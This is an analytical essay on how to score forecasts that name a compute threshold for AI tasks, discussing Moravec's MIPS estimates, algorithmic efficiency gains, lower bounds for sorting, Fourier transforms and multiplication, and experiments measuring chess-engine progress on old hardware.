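# Falling compute requirements and the scoring of compute-threshold forecasts, task by task

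## Forecasts that name a compute threshold, and the problem in scoring them

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence name a compute threshold, the amount of computing power at which machines should match people at a task. "Compute" means either the number of operations a program performs or the rate at which a machine can perform them. The forecaster estimates how much compute the task takes, looks at how quickly computers are getting cheaper, and works out the year in which an affordable machine will be fast enough.

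Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known forecasts of this kind. He began making them in the 1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford, where he found the laboratory's mainframe hopelessly slow for his work on computer vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) put the gap between existing computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of about a million. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that the ideas then current might fail even with a billion times the processing power. He allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. But if McCarthy was right, the hardware a task needs depends mostly on what programmers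 have thought of so far, which makes a fixed compute threshold an odd basis for a forecast.

### Moravec's estimate for the brain

Moravec measured machines in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where one instruction is a step such as adding two ten-digit numbers. His most quoted estimate, in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two.

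Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for everything a human brain does. Moravec then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900. He found that computer performance was doubling about every twelve months in the late 1990s, and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

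Both factors in the multiplication are uncertain. The figure of 100 instructions describes the vision software of the day. A year later, *Robots Among Us* (Moravec, 1999) gave "a few hundred" and called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. The factor of 100,000 depends on what one counts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he had compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina instead and scaled up by number of neurons, which gave 10^13. For the 1998 figure he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Both retina-based estimates used 1,000 MIPS for the retina, so the last tenfold rise came entirely from scaling by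 volume instead of neuron count.

### His figures for single tasks

The brain estimate is an extrapolation. Moravec's figures for particular tasks are based much more closely on programs that existed, so later readers have a better chance of checking them.

| Task | Speed (MIPS) | What Moravec had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | 1 | Thirty years of computer vision |
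| Following complex grey-scale patches | 10 | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| Following moderately unpredictable features such as roads | 100 | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| Coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings | 1,000 | Stereo vision programs, his own among them |
| Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | 10,000 | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |
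| Reading most printed and typewritten text | about 10 | Programs of the late 1980s |
| Transcribing continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words | about 115 | Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon program of 1992 |
| Chess at world-champion level | 3 million | Deep Blue, 1997 |

The entries rest on different kinds of evidence. Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, so 115 MIPS is the speed of a real machine doing the real task. No machine had found objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS. Slower machines had done it in an hour, which at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, and a 10,000-MIPS computer would execute those in under four seconds. Moravec had evidently decided that the task had to take only a few seconds to count.

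The chess figure is also a conversion. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 256 chess-only chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec noted that chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, which gives 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or roughly 3 million MIPS. This is the speed an ordinary computer would have needed to examine as many positions with a chess program of the 1990s. The general-purpose part of Deep Blue ran at only about a thousand MIPS. A program that spent fewer instructions on each position, or played as well while examining fewer positions, would have given a lower figure.

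Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his brain estimate. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was about 1/30 of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had an independent measure of that fraction, and 1/3 or 1/300 would probably have sounded just as plausible.

Most of the table describes what programs had already done by 1998. For tasks not yet achieved, Moravec wrote in 1999 that about 1,000 MIPS, the brainpower of a guppy on his scale, would be enough to guide utility robots reliably through unfamiliar buildings. He wrote that 5,000 MIPS, comparable to a lizard, would run the first robots able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Within about a year, Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, doubled the figure for the same class of robot to 10 billion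 calculations a second, or 10,000 MIPS.

### Operations, training and playing strength

Neural network researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. An instruction in Moravec's sense is a different unit, and comparisons between the two are accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

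A larger problem is that a modern program has two compute figures. Training compute is the total number of operations used, once, to produce the program. Running compute, or inference compute, is what the finished program needs to do the task. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. All of Moravec's thresholds are for running compute. He knew the difference, and expected training to happen on big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, with the result then transferred to the robot. Sphinx II was trained on hundreds of hours of recorded speech, and the 115 MIPS figure excludes that training. Moravec's figure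 therefore can't be compared directly with the training compute of a modern speech recogniser.

MIPS are also a rate, so a forecast that names a threshold in MIPS can't be scored without a time limit. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that had stood for sixty years. The run took about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which a machine with Moravec's 100 million MIPS would finish in a second and a half. Whether the proof required 50 MIPS or 100 million depends on how long the mathematicians were willing to wait.

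The Elo rating scale is a good measure of how well a program plays chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If A's rating exceeds B's by d points, A's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. Equal players expect 50 per cent each, a player with a 200-point lead expects about 76 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, charted the rise of the best chess programs from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Few other tasks have a scale like this, which is one reason chess appears so often in arguments about compute.

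### What goes wrong in the scoring

To score a compute-threshold forecast, an evaluator divides the compute of a system that does the task by the forecaster's figure. The system may be the first that did the task or one that does it now. A ratio near 1 counts as a success, and a ratio of 100 or 1/100 counts as a miss by two orders of magnitude.

Suppose a forecaster in 1985 had predicted that transcribing speech at the level of Sphinx II would take 100 MIPS. In 1992 the forecast would have looked very accurate. If someone later wrote a program that transcribed speech equally well on 1 MIPS, the forecast scored against that program would be too high by a factor of 100, even though neither the forecast nor the task had changed.

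The compute a task takes depends on at least three things: the exact task, how well the program has to do it, and the date, which determines which programs exist. The forecaster supplies only one number. Following a road can mean keeping to an empty highway or getting through a city. Playing chess can mean playing very badly, as the first full chess program did in 1958 on a machine with a fraction of a MIPS, or beating Kasparov. A careful forecaster can specify the task and the standard of performance in advance. The effect of the date is harder to specify, because nobody can list in advance the programs that other people will write.

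In the 1980s, Moravec's own laboratory devised a way for robots to build maps from noisy sensor readings. The method worked well in two dimensions but seemed to need far too much compute in three. Moravec reported that in 1992 "economies of scale and other tricks" cut the compute needed for the three-dimensional version by a factor of 100. By 1999, a test program running at 1,000 MIPS could process a little over one stereo camera view per second, enough for slow travel indoors. Without the 1992 reduction, the same pace would have required about 100,000 MIPS. When better software reduces the compute needed for the same performance, the reduction is called an algorithmic efficiency gain. Anyone who set a compute threshold for three-dimensional mapping in 1991, based on the best method then known, could have been wrong by a factor of 100 a year later, even with no improvement in hardware.

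In 1976, Moravec estimated that matching the human visual system would take about 100,000 PDP-10 computers running tightly written machine code. Programs in interpreted Lisp, which was easier to write but slower to run, would need 10 to 100 times as many. The compute requirement could therefore vary by up to a factor of 100 depending on how the program was written, even if the underlying method stayed the same.

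People disagree about what Moravec's forecasts claimed, and so about how to score them. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec of 1988 promise strong AI for about 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. Moravec's 1988 book had reckoned that, if the trend held, a machine doing 10 trillion operations a second would cost $10 million some time before 2010 and only $1,000 by 2030, and Christiano took the implied date for large effects to be anywhere between the two. The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar point about the 1998 version, in which the hardware was a prerequisite and serious research could start only once it was cheap. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that on Yudkowsky's account machines had passed the threshold in 2008, and human-level AI had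 not followed. A system that does a task with less compute than Moravec named would refute him if he meant that the task needs that much, whereas a fast machine that still cannot do the task would refute him if he meant that success would come soon after the compute arrived.

### The question in the 1998 commentary

The journal that published the 1998 paper also published comments on it, with replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought computer speed was the limit there. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason to expect progress in those fields to follow the hardware. Moravec held that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous speed as well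 as enormous stores of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but thought that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". I think Hanson's objection still applies to the table above, because its entries come from the fields most likely to show a clear relation between speed and performance.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, sent a longer list of comments. He doubted that MIPS could be used to compare very different systems and that the retina was typical of the brain. His own estimate, based on a rough count of signals between columns of cortex, was 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He ended by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?"

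Moravec replied to most of the points on the list. He wrote that standard benchmarks for MIPS usually agreed to within a factor of two, and that volume was a better guide than neuron count because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. The retina might do more or less computation per unit volume than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too high or too low. The closest he came to discussing algorithms was a closing remark that, for robots, control and learning schemes more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior", with the details left to his forthcoming book. He thus granted that a program's organisation matters, but he did not estimate the size of the effect or consider how it would change the 100 million MIPS figure.

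Ten days later, still arguing with Hanson, Moravec wrote out a small model that shows the omission clearly. A researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, and full human performance takes 10^8 MIPS, so 1,000 researchers reach it in about year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on faster machines for the rest moves the date up to year 17, provided that the remaining 125 can make all the necessary discoveries in time. The discoveries are a second condition to meet and never reduce the 10^8 MIPS requirement. If Moravec had let better software halve the requirement each year while hardware doubled, the millionfold gap would have closed in about ten years instead of twenty.

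The chart caption in Moravec's *Power and Presence* rated each animal and machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, which seems to require knowing the best possible program. He was more careful in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), where he explained that his estimate of 100 trillion calculations a second assumes a program that imitates the brain at the scale of edge detectors, with a few hundred thousand calculations a second replacing a few hundred neurons. Imitating every neuron separately would take more computing power, maybe a lot more, but programmers would not have to search for clever methods. Working in units larger than edge detectors would take less, but the right program would be harder to find. Moravec did not claim to know whether a sufficiently abstract program could run on the computers of 2000, as McCarthy's side of the argument had always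 supposed, or whether even the most efficient program would need many times their power and be beyond human ability to devise.

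## What a fixed threshold for a task could mean

A forecaster who gives one number for a task could mean any of four quantities. All four are defined for a fixed task, standard of performance, time limit and kind of machine, and include only the compute used to perform the task.

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(p) | Fixed-program requirement | The compute that one named program p needs | Stays fixed |
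| L | Least possible requirement | The smallest P(p) among all programs, including those nobody has written | Stays fixed |
| B(t) | Best-known requirement | The smallest P(p) among the programs that exist at date t | Falls or stays level |
| F | First-achievement requirement | The compute that the first successful system used | Stays fixed once the success has happened |

B(t) can never drop below L, because the programs that exist are among the possible ones. F can't be lower than B at the date of the first success, and it may well be higher, since the first successful system may have used more compute than its program needed. Deep Blue might have beaten Kasparov with half its chess chips, but IBM never tried. If the first success comes at date t₁, then at any later date t

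L ≤ B(t) ≤ B(t₁) ≤ F.

B(t) can also have a value before F does, because a program can exist before any machine runs it fast enough. Moravec's 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter was such a value.

The maximum subarray problem is a case where B(t) fell almost all the way to L. The task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list that includes some negative numbers. Sherry and Thompson (2021) trace its history in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes about n³ operations on a list of n numbers. Within two years Grenander had a method that takes about n², and Michael Shamos had one that takes about n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found one that takes about n.

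Moravec puts the speed of a medium 1980 machine at a million operations a second. Ignoring constant factors, such a machine would need about 32,000 years to process a list of a million numbers with the brute-force method, eleven and a half days with Grenander's, 20 seconds with Shamos's and one second with Kadane's. Any program has to read each number at least once, so nobody will do much better than Kadane. A forecaster in 1977 who wanted the answer within a second, and who worked from the only method then published, would have named a threshold of a trillion MIPS, but five years later 1 MIPS was enough.

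Few tasks have such an obvious floor. In general, a working program p shows that L is at most P(p), but not how much lower L could be.

### Needed and enough

A forecaster who names X MIPS for a task may mean that no program can do the task with less (L ≥ X), or that some program, whether or not anyone has written it, can do the task with X (L ≤ X).

"X is needed" is a claim about every possible program, so a single program that does the task with less than X refutes it. Establishing it takes a mathematical proof that covers every such program. "X is enough" claims only that at least one suitable program exists, so a working program that uses X establishes it. No failure refutes it, however fast the machine, because nobody can try every program. A team that fails with ten times X has learned that its own program doesn't work, but a better one may exist.

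In *Power and Presence*, Moravec described a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS because research budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. By 1997 personal computers had passed 100 MIPS, and machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. He took this as evidence that computer power determines how fast AI progresses. It is decent evidence that B(t) for those tasks stayed above 1 MIPS for thirty years, but much weaker evidence about L. McCarthy's 1976 reply was that existing computers would be sufficient if people programmed them well enough. That was a claim about L, and thirty years of failure at 1 MIPS could not refute it.

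That makes a claim that some amount of compute is "enough" very hard to refute. Adding a date makes it somewhat easier to test. "By 2030 a program will exist that does this on X" claims that B(2030) ≤ X, which people can check in 2030, though a failure counts only if somebody has tried. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers of a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a human brain, but that nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work any human can do. Kosoy complains that machines had passed the threshold by 2008 and human-level AI had not followed, but Moravec expected that. This defence also means that nothing that failed to happen before the 2020s could have counted against him.

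### Moravec's wording

Moravec's phrases refer to different quantities. The "smallest universal computer needed", the measure used in his 1998 chart, is L with the added condition that the machine be general-purpose. Moravec estimated that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, so the minimum requirement for the same behaviour is higher on general-purpose computers than on purpose-built chips.

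The brain estimate in the same paper is for "very efficient programs" that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time. The estimate is narrower than L because it covers programs of only one design.

The figure of 100 instructions per edge detection is P(p) for the vision programs of the 1990s, and at best B(1997). Moravec seems to have thought that the simplest programs were close to the floor. He wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results came from hand-crafted code that distilled sensor data "with utmost efficiency". He made no such claim about programs at 100 MIPS, which he said had so many parameters that learning set them better than "overburdened programmers" could.

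So he defined L but measured something closer to B(1997). Because B(1997) can't be below L, a figure taken from working programs supports the claim that 1,000 MIPS is enough for the retina's job, provided the programs do the same job, but not the claim that 1,000 MIPS is needed.

### Whether a least possible requirement exists

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no smallest amount of compute that will do them. His speedup theorem applies to any speedup you choose, for example from 2^s steps to s steps. For each choice, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. The same is true of the replacement, and so on without end, so the problem has no fastest program and L does not exist for it.

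Blum's proof builds the problem by going down a list of all programs and choosing the answers so that any program that finishes too quickly gets one wrong. Computing an answer therefore requires re-running programs from the list. A program that stores a record of what happened to the first hundred entries can skip those, which take the most compute. A program that stores a record of the first thousand can skip more, and the record can always be made longer.

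The theorem matters little for forecasts about AI. Blum's problem is artificial, and the argument depends on inputs that grow without limit, but the tasks in forecasts are finite. A chessboard has a finite number of positions, and a digital camera can produce a finite number of different images. On a given digital machine, each program that does a finite task uses some whole number of operations in the worst case. Any collection of whole numbers from zero upwards has a smallest member, so L exists.

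People can find L for very small tasks. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) proved the result in its title by computer search. Finding algorithms had come to need little computation, but proving that no algorithm can manage with one comparison fewer needed much more, and the work for such proofs grew by a factor of about 100 to 300 with each element added to the list. For the median of 16 elements, the search could not decide whether 28 comparisons are enough. If the work kept growing at even the lower rate, the proof for a list of 26 elements would take 10^20 times as much work as the proof for a list of 16, so nobody is going to find L for chess this way.

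Even if somebody did find L, it would be disappointingly low, because a program could use a lookup table. A chess program could store the best move for every legal position. Looking up and making a move would then take perhaps a few hundred operations, few enough for a pocket calculator. Moravec's 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue comes to about 5 × 10^14 instructions for a three-minute move, so L for world-champion chess would be lower than his figure by a factor of about a trillion.

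Playing chess from a lookup table would shift the work from the running program to memory and preparation. The table would have more than 10^40 entries, and filling it in would require solving chess. Chess programs already use this method on a smaller scale, playing endings with seven or fewer pieces from stored tables.

A useful L therefore also needs limits on memory and preparation. Moravec did supply a memory limit. His chart has axes for speed and memory, and he argued that useful computers have about one megabyte for each MIPS. For the brain, he counted 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, which gives 100 million megabytes to go with the 100 million MIPS. A machine with 10^14 bytes can't hold a table with 10^40 entries, so his memory limit rules out the crudest version of the trick.

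He set no comparable limit on preparation, which he left to the factory's big computers. With unlimited preparation, a factory could in principle try every program that fits into 10^14 bytes and ship the fastest one that works. If a threshold limits running compute but not training compute, the program could take any amount of compute to produce, so two forecasters who name the same number of MIPS can be predicting very different achievements.

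### Sorting, Fourier transforms and multiplication

Knowing even the rough size of L requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no program can do the task with less than a certain amount of compute. Sorting is the standard example. A list of n items can start in any of n! orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so a program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to tell the orders apart. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, takes at most about 19 million, so B(t) is within 2.5 per cent of L, and a forecaster could set a threshold for sorting without worrying about better software.

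The bound applies only to programs that sort items by comparing them. Counting sort, which suits whole numbers from a limited range, makes no comparisons and takes about 4n steps. Sherry and Thompson treat the two kinds of sorting as separate problems. Every lower bound assumes a set of permitted operations, and a program that uses other operations can take fewer steps than the bound.

The Fourier transform had no such proof for unrestricted arithmetic. It converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of n frequencies, and a program that follows the definition directly takes about n² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n. For a million samples, that means 20 million operations instead of a trillion. For the next sixty years, nobody improved on n log n by more than a constant factor. The consultant John D.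 Cook wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026) that n log n had seemed as good as anyone could do, as it provably is for sorting.

In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results that its models had produced, including an algorithm that computes the transform in about n (log n)^(1−ε) operations. Cook gives ε as 10^−13. Ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of operations for a million samples by about three parts in ten trillion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but expected no practical use any time soon (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

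Seven weeks later OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Each step, or gate, in such a circuit adds two already available values with any weights, and the circuit's size is the number of gates. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that at least a constant times n √(log n) gates are necessary, and that n (log n)^(1/2+ε) are enough for any ε above zero. A machine-checked proof in the Lean language covers both bounds. The faster construction processes many signals together. A simple polynomial gives the result in almost every position, and the circuit corrects the few exceptions, whose positions are known in advance.

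So for this task, in this model, the growth of L is now known almost exactly, and the FFT's gate count grows faster. But this result depends heavily on the model. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n gates are necessary if no weight in the circuit exceeds one in absolute value. Under that restriction the FFT is optimal up to a constant factor, while without it the FFT uses more gates than necessary by a factor of √(log n). Describing the task as "compute the Fourier transform" doesn't specify whether the weights are restricted.

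Neither theorem yields a threshold in MIPS. Maier calculates that for a signal of a million samples, replacing log n, roughly 20, with its square root would reduce the transform's computation by a factor of at most four or five, even ignoring constant factors. The proof gives no explicit constants for the faster method. The model also leaves out memory access, data movement and the preparation of weights, which dominate the running time of real FFT software. At the sizes people use, the best known program is still some version of the FFT.

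Integer multiplication followed the same pattern. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Anatoly Karatsuba cut this to about n^1.58, and in 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reached n log n log log n. According to Quanta Magazine, Karatsuba's method would need about 165 trillion more steps than theirs to multiply two numbers of a billion digits. Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that n log n was possible, and Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually achieved it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists thought no further improvement was possible.

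The October release also contained an algorithm that multiplies integers in n (log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε equal to 2^−182. David Harvey called the bound "utterly ridiculous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) because, unlike most of the other results in the release, it was not supposed to be true. He also objected to jokes about how small ε is, because earlier records had improved on one another by less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed power of log n eventually outgrows.

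Harvey is right about growth, but growth can be irrelevant to a compute threshold, which concerns a task of a given size. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are so large that the algorithms don't matter at any practical size. Older records had the same problem. In 2007 Martin Fürer found a method that beats Schönhage and Strassen's in theory, but Cook, in *How fast can you multiply really big numbers?*, calculated that it wins only above 2^64 bits, at a time when a billion dollars bought enough memory for a number of about 2^57 bits. Course notes from the University of Waterloo report that in GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, Karatsuba's method can beat the school method for numbers as short as ten machine words. So B(t) for multiplication is a different number at each length, and it comes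 from a different program.

Experts can overestimate L, as specialists did for integer multiplication, or underestimate it, as many did for matrix multiplication. The school method multiplies two n × n matrices in n³ steps, and the question was how small the exponent could get. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A forecaster who had based a threshold on the consensus would have been wrong in both cases, even though both problems can be stated in one line.

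### How often the best-known requirement falls

Three famous problems may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson assembled a much larger sample of 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms for one problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They included only problems with exact solutions and counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. They measured hardware improvement by the rise in scores on SPECInt, a standard processor benchmark, between 1978 and 2017.

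Just under half the families showed little or no improvement. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because somebody found a method whose compute requirement grew as a power of the problem size n, to replace one whose requirement grew exponentially. For the rest, the rate of improvement depended on the size of the problem.

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
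|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Over twenty years the three medians compound to factors of about 3, 16 and 140. The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. The spread within a single family can be even wider. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most like a given one, the total improvement was 15-fold at a hundred items and about 4 million-fold at a hundred million. The annual rates also average over long flat stretches and sudden jumps, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict B(t) for a particular year.

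These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large, as the galactic algorithms show. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed actual step counts for the first and last algorithm in 65 per cent of the families and found nearly the same improvements with constants included. They acknowledge that the unmeasured families may be worse, and cite matrix multiplication, where they knew of no working implementations of the record-holding methods from 1990 onwards.

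Some of the families that did not improve had little or no room to do so. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) summarises a later survey of the same collection, which found that 64 per cent of the algorithms matched a proven lower bound on growth. A fixed threshold is therefore often reasonable for textbook problems, because the requirement either stopped falling long ago or can fall only by a constant factor.

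### Vision has no comparable floor

That reassurance does not apply to Moravec's tasks. Sherry and Thompson excluded problems whose solutions are imprecise even in theory. Their example is detecting the parts of an image that might be edges, the same operation from which Moravec derived his figure for the retina. They also excluded studies of chess ratings because such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or verifiably optimal answers.

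Proving a lower bound requires an exact statement of the problem. "Sort this list" is exact, but for "find the edges a person would find" or "recognise this face as well as a person does", the right answers come from people, so there is no formula to base a proof on. An evaluator can make such a task exact by replacing it with a fixed set of test images with agreed labels, but a program can then again solve it with a lookup table, by storing the labels.

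Defining a task exactly would not be enough, because theorists have had great difficulty proving lower bounds for general computation even on simple, fully defined problems. An example is element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the items on a list are different. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that every earlier bound for problems of this kind on Boolean circuits, which are networks of elementary logic gates, was only proportional to the length of the input. OpenAI's paper on matrices contained the first bound that grows faster than that, by some power of log n. Go Check Yourself (2026) points out in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* that the power is still unknown, so the theorem does not yet give a numerical bound for a list of any particular length.

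For a vision task, about the only safe lower bound comes from the fact that a program must read its input. The retina handles a million image points ten times a second, so at one instruction per point the bound is 10 MIPS. Instructions that handle several points at once would lower it. The upper bound is Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS, which came from working programs. The range is therefore at least a hundredfold for the one part of the brain that he thought people understood well enough to measure. Every program that finds the same edges with fewer instructions lowers the upper bound.

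## Old and new programs on matched hardware

An experimenter can measure how much compute a particular chess program needs by slowing it down until it only just plays at a chosen standard, then counting the operations. Nobody can work out the least compute that any possible program would need, but measuring an old program and a new one this way gives the algorithmic efficiency gain between them, separately from any change in hardware.

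Historical ratings alone can't give this number, because programs and machines improved together. In 2008, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by the equivalent of four years of ordinary progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The association had moved some programs to faster machines with four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead at the same time. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, could separate the two causes only because other rating lists had kept their old hardware and showed a smaller jump. The new machines seem to have added about 120 Elo points, and Rybka the rest.

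### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a cleaner experiment. It would use two chess engines (the parts of chess programs that choose the moves), one old and one new, each close to the best of its time. The experimenter would first run the old engine on the hardware of its own day and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The experimenter would then run the new engine on modern hardware and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

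Both matches measure the same ratio, at different strengths of play. If P_old(s) and P_new(s) are the compute that the two engines need to play at strength s, the efficiency gain at that strength is

gain(s) = P_old(s) / P_new(s).

The matches on old and modern hardware measure the gain at the old and modern standards of play, respectively. Christiano imagined that the new engine might win on 1 per cent of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern hardware.

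He wanted to split progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A trick for skipping unpromising lines of play may save much work in an engine that looks twenty moves ahead but almost none in one that looks four ahead, so its benefit depends on fast hardware. If new software improved play equally at every speed, the matches on old and modern hardware would give the same factor. Any excess in the modern match is due to adaptation, though the match on old hardware probably understates what programmers could do with slow machines, because they stopped working on them long ago.

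A scale-dependent gain is an efficiency gain that changes with the amount of compute. The match on modern hardware measures the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow for it to perform as well as the new method.

Christiano also asked for controls. The new engine should have only as much memory as the old machine. It should do without endgame tables, opening books and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more compute than the old engine's developers could have obtained. He wanted the result checked with a third engine, in case one of the two happened to play unusually well or badly against the other.

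### Stockfish on a desktop computer of 1994

Half of the experiment had already been done. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a free, volunteer-developed chess engine. This version judges positions by hand-written rules, without a neural network. Hippke ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. Hippke simulated older hardware by capping the number of nodes (positions an engine examines), and used old benchmarks to work out which processors could have examined that many at a tournament pace.

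With 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 played at about 3400 Elo. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, roughly Kasparov's in 1997. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale for desktop computers in 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS. By Moravec's conversion, Deep Blue had needed 3 million MIPS. Hippke thought the compute figures were probably accurate to within 20 per cent, and certainly to within 50.

That was optimistic. Hippke (2021) repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and got a result with the same general shape but different numbers. The new baseline came from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where volunteers play engines against one another under fixed conditions. CCRL rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz processor with 22.5 seconds, or 17.5 million nodes, per move. Hippke then played the engine against a copy with half the time, measured how many points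 the copy lost, and kept halving the time in this way, for twelve halvings in all.

The estimated date at which a good home computer could have run Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. The lead over the engines that existed on home computers shrank from about fifteen years to about ten. Hippke blamed the MIPS figures, which came from online lists, and now preferred speeds in nodes per second measured by running Stockfish on old machines.

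Even 1997 looks too late on Hippke's own numbers. Interpolating between the new results gives about 83,000 nodes a move for 2850 Elo. A 75 MHz Pentium of 1995, which Hippke lists at 6,200 nodes a second, would search these in 13 seconds, well within the 22.5 that the baseline allows. A 386 of 1989, at 1,000 nodes a second, would take 83 seconds, which is acceptable in a championship game with three minutes a move. But Hippke warned that the dates before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few in speed, and a real 386 would also have had far too little memory.

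The node count itself looks sound. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which reports more than 110,000 games, also found that Stockfish needs fewer than 100,000 nodes a move to beat an engine about as strong as the best human players. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is over 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needed. Deep Blue's chips did different work on each position than Stockfish does, so this isn't a ratio of operations, but most of the improvement clearly comes from searching fewer positions.

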